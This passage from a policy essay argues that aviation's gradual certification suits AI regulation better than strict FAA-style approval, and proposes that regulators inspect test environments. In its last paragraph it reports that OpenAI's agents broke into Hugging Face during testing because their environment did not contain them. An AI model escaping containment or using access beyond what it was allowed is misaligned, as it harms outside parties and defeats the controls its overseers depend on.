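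The New Lines Institute (2026) argues that today's general-purpose models cannot meet the bar for safety-critical applications, where a failure would harm people or the environment. An agency that applied the FAA's standards literally would therefore approve frontier models, at most, for narrow, low-stakes tasks. The FAA can be this strict with little disruption because airliners don't need neural networks to fly. An AI agency would be taking away products that people already use, and would face heavy pressure to lower the standard while still calling the result certification. The public might then trust an AI certificate as much as an aircraft certificate, with much less reason to.

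Aviation's gradual approval of new uses is a better model for AI. Regulators begin with uses where failure does little damage, require manufacturers to declare the conditions they have tested, and allow more critical uses as the evidence improves. An AI regulator could do the same with each new ability, for instance by letting an agent draft payments for a person to approve before letting it send them on its own.

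Even the first test needs safeguards, however. The FAA generally keeps experimental aircraft away from densely populated areas and does not let them carry paying passengers, so a failed test mostly endangers the crew. OpenAI's agents were also still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, but their test environment did not contain them. A regulator that copied aviation's gradual approach would have to inspect the test environment before allowing the first test.
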